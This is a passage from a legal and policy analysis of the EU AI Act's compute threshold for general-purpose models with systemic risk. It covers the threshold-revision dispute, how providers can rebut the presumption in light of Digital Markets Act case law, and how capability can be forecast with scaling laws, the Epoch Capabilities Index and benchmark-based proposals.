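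A single company can move a relative threshold. Without Grok-3, the largest run among the 25 would be Claude Opus 4, the threshold would fall to one tenth of that, or 1.5 × 10^25, and the rule would catch 18 of the remaining 24 models instead of 5. A provider planning its next model would also have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they rarely publish. The Commission could solve that problem by announcing a figure at fixed intervals, since it receives compute estimates in the notifications. Erben and colleagues propose something similar, with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. But a relative rule would still sort models by compute, so the six models it catches include Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

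Only benchmarks address that error. A benchmark score could serve as an additional trigger, to cover capable models below the compute threshold, and raising the threshold would make such models more common. It could also serve as an alternative to compute, to exclude weaker models above the threshold. The lobby-register submission proposes the second use as an option for providers, but concedes that benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty to rely on fully, because models reach the maximum scores and developers keep replacing the tests. Making the benchmark optional would also mostly help providers who expect to score low.

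A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* sketches a score that would combine several general tests into one weighted measure and compare the result with that of a reference model chosen by the authority. The authority would have to replace the reference model as leading models improve, so benchmarks need updating just as a compute threshold does.

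Benchmarks cannot replace compute for early notification because they require a model to test, which is why legislators chose compute. The most defensible approach is probably to use a compute threshold, reviewed by the Commission on a schedule, to decide who has to report, and then to test capability once the model exists. Recital 111 already describes roughly this arrangement, with a threshold that the Commission adjusts over time and supplements with benchmarks.

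### The dispute over using the power

France asked for the threshold to be updated before the duties applied. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reports that a French government document of 20 January 2025 sought an updated threshold, with new criteria and indicators, by 2 August of that year. The document also asked for a pause in new legislation. The two requests are compatible because the Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act.

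Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Germany joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. France's motive is fairly plain, since a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would free Mistral, its best-known AI company, from the presumption for its two largest listed models, which Epoch estimates at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

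The chairs of the Code's security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had no such interest but came to a similar view. In a July 2025 statement, they wrote that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models and that the Commission "needs to use" the tools it has, which include raising the threshold. They also suggested a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capability, and a public statement that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. Their argument carries more weight than the governments' because they had just written the rules in question and intended them for a small group of companies.

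Legal predictability is the main argument for leaving the threshold at 10^25. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, and they can plan around a fixed number without knowing anything about their competitors. Raising the threshold could leave a provider with a testing programme it has just built and no longer needs, while lowering it could impose new duties on a provider whose model is already in training. Article 51(3) contains no transitional rule for either case.

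However, the argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act has made clear from the start that the figure will change, so providers cannot reasonably count on it staying the same. They could plan more easily for a scheduled review than for the current uncertainty about whether and when the Commission will act. An outdated threshold also makes the outcome less predictable for companies with older or weaker models, because each must argue that its model is an exception.

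The European Commission says in its FAQ that it may adjust the compute threshold or add others so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models. It moved quickly on the indicative figure for general-purpose models, which it could change without a delegated act. After a consultation in spring 2025, it changed that figure to 10^23 because several of the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects that it no longer considered representative.

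The Commission has been slower to act on the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that it would inform the member states of its plans at a meeting on 18 September, and that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but reports that the Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to amending the threshold in April. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months.

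As of late October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged, and the European Parliament describes no other amendment in its history of the Act, updated on 21 October. The 2023 threshold was therefore still in place when the Commission's power to fine providers took effect in August.

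## How a provider contests the classification

While the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a provider whose model exceeds it but is less capable than the leading models has to make its own case for rebuttal under Article 52(2) of the AI Act. The key phrases of that paragraph come almost word for word from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms. Companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have already tried to rebut presumptions under the DMA, and their cases are the best guide to how strict the Commission and the courts may be with AI models.

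### From filing to decision

The provider must file its arguments with its notification, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Because the model often does not exist yet, the European Commission accepts forecasts as well as results. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for whatever the provider knows at that point about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark scores, and strongly advises adding technical details such as architecture, data processing and expected tool use.

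The provider bears the burden of proving that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, and it loses if the evidence is thin or ambiguous.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". It considers how strongly the model's training compute indicates that it belongs among them, including how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and anything else that affects capability. Mistral Large, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would start with a stronger case than a model at 10^26. But distance from the threshold is weak evidence by itself. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is at three times the threshold but used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute. The comparison with Grok-3 is better evidence of whether the model is near the frontier, and the guidelines allow for it.

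The European Commission must hear the provider before it rejects a rebuttal. It sends the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider can respond and consult its file. The guidelines derive these rights from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal.

A provider's access to the file does not extend to other companies' business secrets. This could matter a good deal because capability is judged relative to other models. If the Commission compares a model with competitors' unpublished test results, the provider may have to respond without seeing those results.

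Filing a rebuttal does not suspend any duties, so even a provider with an excellent case has to test and secure its model until the Commission answers. In the Commission's view, the model enters the systemic-risk class when it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and a rejection only confirms this. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the model leaves the class on the day the provider learns of the decision, without retroactive effect.

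Training a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On 10,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation, the run would last 25 days and pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 24. Suppose the provider files a rebuttal two weeks before the run starts, and the Commission accepts it nine weeks after filing, the time it took to decide ByteDance's case under the DMA. The model would still have been classified as posing systemic risk for almost four weeks.

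Article 52(3) is less clear than the guidelines about when systemic-risk status begins. It provides that after the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the model "shall be considered" to be one with systemic risk, which could mean that the status begins only then. Article 51(1) better supports the Commission's reading, because it classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as one with systemic risk without requiring any decision.

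An acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if the information it gave turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then turn the acceptance into a rejection. Benchmark results far above the provider's forecast would be an obvious reason to do so. Heavy post-training could be another, since all versions from one pre-training run count as the same model. The Commission can also still designate the model later under Annex XIII, for instance if it gains a very large number of users.

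### Lack of capability and lack of risk

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The first argument relies on Article 3(65), which limits systemic risk to risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission considers this argument appropriate when only the compute presumption triggered the notification and the provider thinks the presumption is wrong about its model.

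This argument does not fit the wording of Article 52(2) well. That paragraph applies to the provider of a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. The provider may argue that "although it meets that requirement" the model poses no systemic risks, "due to its specific characteristics". On a literal reading, a provider that files a rebuttal concedes that its model has high-impact capabilities and disputes only whether it poses systemic risks. The Commission avoids this result by treating the compute threshold as the requirement, so that the provider concedes only its compute figure.

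The Commission is probably right, because Article 51(2) only presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the presumption would work like a fixed rule if providers had no procedure for contesting it. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected a similar reading of the Digital Markets Act in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) on ByteDance. A recital of that law mentions only one kind of evidence against one of its presumptions, and that evidence largely repeats the threshold itself. The court held that companies could use other evidence too, since the presumption would otherwise be impossible to rebut in practice.

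A rival AI company could still use the literal reading in court to try to overturn an accepted rebuttal, arguing that Article 52(2) never allowed the capability argument. In a comparable case, the browser company Opera is challenging the Commission's decision to release several Microsoft services from the DMA, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a report on the ByteDance appeal.

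The argument that a capable model poses no systemic risk matches the wording of Article 52(2), but the Commission has left little scope for it. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that such models may exist but gives no example. It also rules out the most natural argument, that the provider has dealt with the danger. Mitigations, whether in place or planned, do not take a model out of the class. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count its existing measures toward that duty.

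One objection to disregarding safeguards is based on the Act's text. The Act defines risk partly by the probability of harm, which an effective safeguard reduces. Article 52(2) also concerns whether a model presents systemic risks, not whether it would present them without safeguards.

But counting safeguards would defeat the purpose of the class. Article 55 requires providers of models in the class to mitigate systemic risks. If successful mitigation removed a model from the class, its provider would no longer have to maintain the safeguards, test whether they still worked, or report serious incidents when they failed. Many safeguards are also easy to undo. Anyone with a model's parameters can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

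The exclusion is harder to apply to measures that shape what a model learns. If a provider removes texts on dangerous viruses from the training data, the removal is a mitigation because it was done for safety, but the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is plausibly also one of its "specific characteristics". The guidelines support both readings, since they exclude mitigations but list data curation among the facts that bear on capability. The provider would do best to present the missing knowledge as a missing capability. It might still lose if the model matched the leading models in everything else, because the Act does not clearly require a model to match them in every field to be classified as posing systemic risk.

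Without mitigations to cite, the provider of a highly capable model has to rely on the rest of the definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the Union market and the ability to spread at scale. It could point out that the model has few customers. That would address the concern about reach but not the one about foreseeable harm, and limiting customers is a reversible commercial decision, not a characteristic of the model.

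A provider has a more promising case if its model's abilities are very uneven, for example if it matches the leading models in mathematics but cannot write working attack code or give useful help with biology. Even then, the provider would have to rule out every other serious effect on health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. That is very hard to prove, so nearly all serious rebuttals are likely to be about capability.

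### The standard of proof

Under Article 52(2) a provider needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," its model does not belong in the class. Article 3(5) of the DMA contains the same phrase. That law imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. As the General Court sets out, the DMA presumes that a company meets the three legal requirements for a gatekeeper when it exceeds certain figures:

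- For a significant impact on the EU's internal market, a turnover in the Union of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the same service available in at least three member states.
- For an important gateway, at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union.
- For an entrenched and durable position, those user numbers in each of the last three years.

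The Commission clearly wrote the AI guidelines with the DMA in mind. Their sentence on the burden of proof repeats recital 23 of the DMA nearly word for word, including the plural "quantitative thresholds", although Article 51(2) of the AI Act has only one. The guidelines also adopt the DMA's test, which requires a company to present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. Under the DMA, arguments are "sufficiently substantiated" only if they manifestly call the presumptions into question.

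ByteDance argued for a lower standard, under which "doubts", or prima facie evidence (evidence that is enough at first sight), would oblige the Commission to look further. The General Court disagreed in July 2024. It inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high, and that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. The company does not, however, have to refute the presumption conclusively. Under the same standard, an AI provider would not need to prove beyond dispute that its model is inferior, but mixed benchmark results that merely created uncertainty would not be enough.

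ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. The court's Grand Chamber, a panel for important cases, heard the appeal in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi recommended that the judges dismiss it. An Advocate General gives the court an independent opinion, which the judges follow in around four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. A judgment was expected in the coming months, according to the same article.

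Biondi's opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments, including those on the standard of proof. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the high standard and restated it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling" and free of easily spotted weak points. Biondi also called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate.

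That remark could matter for AI models, because if the standard does not depend on "exceptionally", it depends mainly on "manifestly", which the legislators left out of the AI Act. They had the DMA's text when they wrote Article 52, and a provider could argue that they omitted the word on purpose to set a lower bar. The standard also has little case law behind it. In Schrepel's search of 1,061 judgments, the phrase "high degree of plausibility" appears only in the ByteDance ruling.

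However, dropping "manifestly" would not necessarily help providers. Article 52 requires them to "demonstrate" that their model poses no systemic risk, which normally takes more than calling the risk into question. The guidelines apply the DMA test only to the capability argument, so a provider that concedes capability but disputes risk would presumably have to meet the Act's "demonstrate" standard, which may be stricter.

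Unlike the AI Act, the DMA also lets the Commission open a market investigation to examine the matter in depth when a company passes the test in Article 3(5). In Biondi's view the Commission must do so, even though the text uses the word "may". In some DMA decisions, the Commission has set a higher standard for releasing a company without an investigation, requiring arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" show that the company is not a gatekeeper. The General Court did not have to decide whether this distinction is correct.

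Under the AI Act, a successful rebuttal releases a model from the systemic-risk classification without an intermediate investigation. If the Commission applies its guidelines as written, evidence that would only lead to an investigation of a platform under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would be enough to release an AI model. The Commission seems more likely to be cautious and reject cases it would have investigated under the DMA, because it has no intermediate option.

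### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

ByteDance's rebuttal failed even though some of its facts were undisputed. Its turnover in the Union was below €7.5 billion in all three years, but its worldwide market value exceeded €75 billion, and meeting either threshold is enough. It argued that most of this value came from its business in China and was a poor measure of its importance in Europe. It also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway, because many of its users were also on other social networks, competitors had copied its short-video format, and it lacked a group of connected services like Meta's.

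The General Court found that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss the low turnover as irrelevant, because together with other evidence it might have shown that ByteDance's presence in Europe was limited. But ByteDance had not shown that anything prevented it from using its Chinese wealth to strengthen TikTok in the Union. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court considered it common for people to use several networks, and easy to explain, since many had joined Facebook and Instagram before TikTok arrived. TikTok had 125 million users in the Union in 2022, almost three times the threshold.

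An AI provider could make the same mistake as ByteDance, which explained where its market value came from without proving what followed from that. Suppose the provider argues that its model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP because the training was inefficient. This may be true, and it weakens the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't show how capable the model is. The provider would also need results showing that the model is less capable than the leading models.

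Meta tried to keep two services out of its designation. It described Messenger as merely Facebook's chat function. The General Court of the European Union rejected this in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) on Meta, partly because people on mobile phones have to download and open a separate Messenger app. For Marketplace, Facebook's classified ads service, Meta pointed to strict limits on listings per user that it had introduced in 2023. The law firm De Bandt explains that these limits could have removed business users from the platform. The Commission dismissed the evidence without opening an investigation.

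Meta tightened the rules further in December 2023 and January 2024. In April 2025 the Commission concluded that Marketplace no longer had 10,000 business users and repealed that part of the designation. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the Marketplace designation but upheld the rest of the decision, according to kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026). Unlike a repeal, which applies only from its own date, an annulment applies from the start.

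Other companies did better. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Commission accepted Samsung's rebuttal for its web browser outright in 2023. The Commission investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing, browser Edge and advertising service, and decided not to designate any of the four. No service whose rebuttal led to a market investigation was designated. The Commission presumably investigates only the stronger cases, so this does not prove that an investigation changes the result. But four of the five successful rebuttals named here went through a market investigation, a stage that AI providers do not have.

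### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI Act and the DMA both use figures as evidence of something that isn't a figure, but the DMA's figures are much more closely tied to what they are meant to show. A platform with 125 million users is likely to be an important gateway because it has those users, whereas a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may be leading or mediocre.

Rebutting the AI Act's presumption requires different evidence from rebutting the presumptions in the DMA. Recital 23 of the DMA limits rebuttals to elements that relate directly to the quantitative criteria. The General Court read this limit generously and admitted evidence not expressed in figures, but it still required a direct link to one of the presumptions. If the same limit applied to compute, an AI provider could hardly rebut the presumption, because the compute figure is usually correct and the dispute is about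 what it proves. The AI Act guidelines contain no such limit and invite any information that may bear on capability.

A platform can also count its users without data from its competitors, whereas an AI provider has to show how its model compares with the leading models, whose best results may be unpublished. The DMA uses figures from completed financial years, but an AI provider may have to predict, before training its model, how it will perform against rival models the provider has not seen.

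Even counting users can be difficult. Under the Digital Services Act, a related law on online platforms, stricter duties can apply from 45 million monthly users in the Union. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how the operator of the website Stripchat reported about 31 million users, while the Commission calculated about 62 million. They differed mainly on whether to subtract the 49% of visitors who left after one page. The law prescribes no method, but the General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission could reject the operator's method as long as it gave sufficient reasons.

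Companies also dispute whether separate versions of a product count as one. The General Court agreed with the Commission that Apple's separate versions of the App Store for different devices form one service because they share the same purpose (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). AI providers could similarly dispute the Commission's view that all versions from one pre-training run are a single model.

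Estimates of relative capability will leave even more room for disagreement than user counts, which can differ by a factor of two. The provider bears the burden of proof, which often decides such disputes. The Stripchat ruling suggests that the Commission could reject a provider's choice of benchmarks without first setting its own method, as long as it explains the rejection.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
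|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Turnover or market value, user numbers, years | Training compute |
| What the company contests | Market impact, gateway role or entrenched position | High-impact capabilities or systemic risk |
| Effect of a strong rebuttal | Market investigation, or release without one | Release |
| Time limit for the decision | 45 working days | None in Article 52 |
| Start of the duties | Up to six months after designation | When the model meets the condition |
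| Way out if the facts change later | Repeal of the designation | Reassessment, only for models designated under Annex XIII |

### No deadline for the decision

The last three rows of the table show that AI providers are in a weaker position than platforms. Under the DMA, a slow decision would benefit the company, because its duties start only after designation. The Commission has to act within 45 working days, and it decided ByteDance's case in about nine weeks. Under the AI Act, the duties apply while the Commission deliberates, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision. A provider with a convincing rebuttal could pay for months of testing and security work that turns out not to have been required.

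A delay also makes the decision less useful, because a model may lead for only a few months before its successor replaces it. Article 52 does not guarantee the fast procedure that the chairs of the Code of Practice's security chapter asked for.

General EU law offers some protection against delay. Article 41 of the Charter entitles companies to a decision "within a reasonable time". Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provider can formally call on the Commission to act and go to court if it has not taken a position within two months. But a lawsuit is slow, and a provider may hesitate to sue the authority that supervises it. The Commission could solve most of the problem by committing to a deadline in its guidelines, which it can revise without new legislation.

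Notifying early could weaken a provider's rebuttal, however, if it has only forecasts to submit. Schrepel reports Biondi's view that, under the DMA, a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification. The AI Act likewise refers to arguments that the provider presents "with its notification". If the courts read that phrase as strictly, a provider that notifies before training, as the Commission expects, could not later add the finished model's benchmark scores.

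The guidelines give the provider a hearing on the draft decision but do not state whether it may submit new evidence then. The Commission should admit test results as soon as they exist, because its task is to find out how capable the model is, and test results are better evidence of that than a forecast.

### Models that fall behind after a rejection

Suppose the Commission rejects a rebuttal in 2026 because the model's capabilities are close to those of the most advanced models. By 2028 the most advanced models are far more capable, and the provider's model no longer has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. The provider still cannot request a reassessment, because Article 52(5) gives that right only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII.

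The result is hard to justify. Two providers could have equally outdated models, and the one that notified the Commission properly would have fewer rights than the one whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative. The provider also cannot bring its model back under the threshold, because the compute already used to train it cannot be reduced. Meta, by contrast, got Marketplace out of the DMA by changing the service until it had fewer business users.

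Going to court would rarely help. EU courts judge a decision by the facts when the Commission made it, so later progress by competitors is irrelevant. They are also slow. The General Court took until July 2024 to rule on ByteDance's September 2023 designation as a gatekeeper, despite using an expedited procedure, and until June 2026 to rule on Meta's, which was made the same day. A gatekeeper loses its status if the court annuls its designation, but a court victory might not immediately end an AI model's classification, which comes from the presumption. If the court annulled the Commission's rejection of a rebuttal, the Commission would probably just have to decide on the rebuttal again.

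The AI Act itself gives the provider better arguments. A model that has fallen far behind the most advanced models no longer meets the legal test of high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission's duty to keep its list of models up to date makes most sense if models can leave the list as well as join it. The general EU law principle of equal treatment also supports giving both groups of providers the same opportunity.

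None of this gives the provider a right to a new decision by a certain date. The guidelines explain how the Commission can turn an acceptance into a rejection when the facts change, but not how it can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Article 52 doesn't forbid the latter, so the Commission could promise in its guidelines to reconsider rejections on the terms of Article 52(5), which require a six-month wait and new, objective reasons. The Commission could also raise the threshold by delegated act, which would end the presumption for many older models at once. Without either step, the provider depends on the Commission choosing to reconsider.

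### What outsiders can learn

Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish rebuttals or its decisions on them, and outsiders cannot tell from the public list of models with systemic risk whether any provider has filed a rebuttal. A model may be missing from the list because the Commission accepted a rebuttal, because the provider failed to notify the Commission, or because the model never reached the threshold. The provider of a listed model may have filed an unsuccessful rebuttal or none at all. Outsiders would have to learn of a rebuttal from the provider, the Commission or a court case.

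The DMA cases are much better documented, because public versions of the Commission's decisions and the court judgments describe the companies' evidence. However, Comte (2026) reports in *ByteDance's lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges* that the General Court refused one of ByteDance's lawyers access to Commission documents on the designation, relying on an exception that protects court proceedings.

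Secrecy keeps technical details, such as a model's architecture and training methods, from competitors. But it also prevents providers preparing a rebuttal from studying successful ones. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a short version of each decision that gives the type of evidence, the comparison made and the reasons, but omits confidential details.

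## What counts as evidence that a model is not among the most advanced

There are no published rebuttals, so a provider has to base its case on a few paragraphs of the Commission's guidelines. These give a fairly specific list of what to submit but almost no guidance on what would be sufficient.

### What the Commission asks for and what it leaves open

Benchmark results, achieved or forecast, are the core of the file. The European Commission suggests "scaling analyses", meaning extrapolations from smaller models, as a basis for the forecasts. It lists the other information it would like without explaining what each item is for, but the uses are fairly easy to see:

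| Information | What it can help to show |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Whether the model resembles the smaller ones from which the provider extrapolates |
| Number of training examples, data curation and processing | Whether the compute went into good data or into repetitive, low-quality data |
| Training techniques | How much the model may still gain after pre-training |
| Input and output modalities (text, images, audio) | Which kinds of task the model cannot do at all |
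| Expected tool use | Whether to test the model alone or with a browser, a command line and other software |
| Expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | Whether it can manage long documents and long tasks |

The Commission has not said which benchmarks or comparison models a provider should use, or how far behind the provider's model must be. The provider could compare its model with the best model overall, with the best model from each leading company, or with every model released in the past year, and the answer might differ each time. It could also choose tests of mathematics or of programming. The only guidance on the size of the gap is the "manifestly" test. The provider has to make these choices itself and defend them to the Commission.

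### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

A provider that notifies before training has no benchmark scores, so it has to forecast them. Developers usually first predict the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and then convert it into a benchmark score.

The first step uses a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022):

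L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

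Take a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens, which needs 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold:

L = 1.69 + 0.058 + 0.082 = 1.83

For a model with a tenth of the compute (63 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens), the same formula gives a loss of 1.89. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only 0.06, or about 3%. The constants apply to the data and architecture that DeepMind used, so a provider would have to fit its own constants on a series of small models trained the same way as the planned one.

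The second step is harder. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the model is too weak for the test, rise steeply, and flatten out near the maximum. One way to write this is:

score = σ(a × (L₀ − L)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

L₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the answers right, and a is the steepness of the curve. If L₀ is 1.86 and a is 20, both invented for illustration, the smaller model scores 35% and the larger one 65%. If the predicted loss is off by 0.01, about half a percent, the larger model's forecast score could be anywhere from 60% to 69%.

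That example assumes that the provider knows the curve, but the provider has to estimate it from its small models. On a hard test these may all score close to zero, which reveals very little about where the steep part begins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so a statistical fit probably overestimates their difficulty. This error helps the provider's rebuttal because it makes the forecast too low.

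Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) favour benchmarks as a legal test, but in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* they call the prediction of capabilities from scaling laws "still elusive" and propose testing finished models instead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A finished model can take the same tests as its competitors, but any one test gives a narrow view, and the leaders soon reach its maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one number. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study, developed the method. It rests on one equation:

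score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4, the equation predicts scores of 39% for GPT-4.5 and 86% for GPT-5. To estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, a program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, in their case 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlap, the program can also compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

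Only differences between capabilities affect the predicted scores, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit of the original scale is then worth about 24 index points, and the index has no maximum.

The equation fits the scores well but not tightly. It explains on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The index also tracks the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR, which is how long a task takes a human when a model succeeds at it half the time. In a test on models that Ho and colleagues left out of the fit, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

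Several features of the index matter to anyone who wants to use it in a rebuttal:

- A single number hides uneven abilities. Claude models do better than their capability predicts on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field, and it publishes separate figures for mathematics, software and cyber skills.
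- A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, so a provider with a new or unreleased model has to produce or commission them first.
- Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models or tests, which can move old scores. Its table from early September 2026 has GPT-4 at 126, while Globaia, a website that republishes the index, had it at 122 in November. The recalculation may explain this, or the two may refer to different versions of GPT-4.
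- Developers can train towards popular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. If the leaders do this more than the provider does, the index exaggerates the provider's lag.

Using a different index does not necessarily change the direction of a result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, repeated its analysis with a competing index from the company Artificial Analysis, and the findings on its first two hypotheses did not change direction. The size of a gap does depend on the index, since each has its own scale.

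### How far a forecast can miss

The index also makes it possible to estimate forecast errors in a common unit. Ho and colleagues model capability as a function of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is how much extra compute helps. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, or 0.168 on average. Doubling compute then adds about 3 index points, and a tenfold increase adds between 7 and 11.

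The 30% error that the Commission tolerates in a compute estimate corresponds to only about 1 point. A provider that extrapolates from models a tenth of the size and gets k wrong might miss by another 2 or 3. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. With the same algorithms, a developer would need more than 30 times the compute to gain that much. Other things being equal, a model trained with twice the threshold amount of compute is therefore only slightly better than one exactly at the threshold.

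Post-training can raise a model's score by far more than doubling its compute does. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and Epoch gives it a score of 133.1. Less than four weeks later DeepSeek released R1, made by training the same base model to reason, and R1 scores 139.7. By December 2025 the company had developed the same line into V3.2, with some additional pre-training, and reached 146.5. The score had risen 13 points in a year without a new large pre-training run from scratch. Similarly, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers scores almost 6 points more than the one that doesn't.

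A forecast that stops at pre-training will therefore be too low if the provider later trains the model to reason. Since the later versions count as the same model, the forecast should also cover planned post-training.

Forecasts of the frontier have been too low because progress sped up. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend as of September 2024, and their forecast was somewhat lower than what the leading models achieved over the next year. They chose that date as a hard test because it came just before the first reasoning models. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration slightly earlier, to April 2024, and estimates that progress became 90% faster.

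This second kind of miss would not help a provider much, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If the frontier rises another 10 points before release, the model will be further behind than the provider claimed in its filing, but the provider cannot count on that rise when it files.

### What the Joint Research Centre has published

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on turning benchmarks into a legal test. It convened 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and the European Commission (2025) announced their six studies in October 2025. The studies give the authors' views and do not bind the Commission.

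Hobbhahn and colleagues come closest to filling the gaps in the guidelines. They propose a set of six tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and small samples of SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering). They combine the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the models. For the first four tests, with scores written as fractions, the weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 from the weighted sum gives the final score.

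With GPT-4o as the reference model, the threshold for high-impact capabilities is 0.99.

In their demonstration with 33 models, this approach classifies some models differently from the compute presumption. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 0.52 and falls below the threshold, while Qwen2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 1.11 and exceeds it. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.05. Scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198, would have put it over, so no provider could call the gap manifest.

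The component behind the combined score also accounts for only 69% of the variance between models. But the ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one of the four tests, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original, where 1 would mean no change in order.

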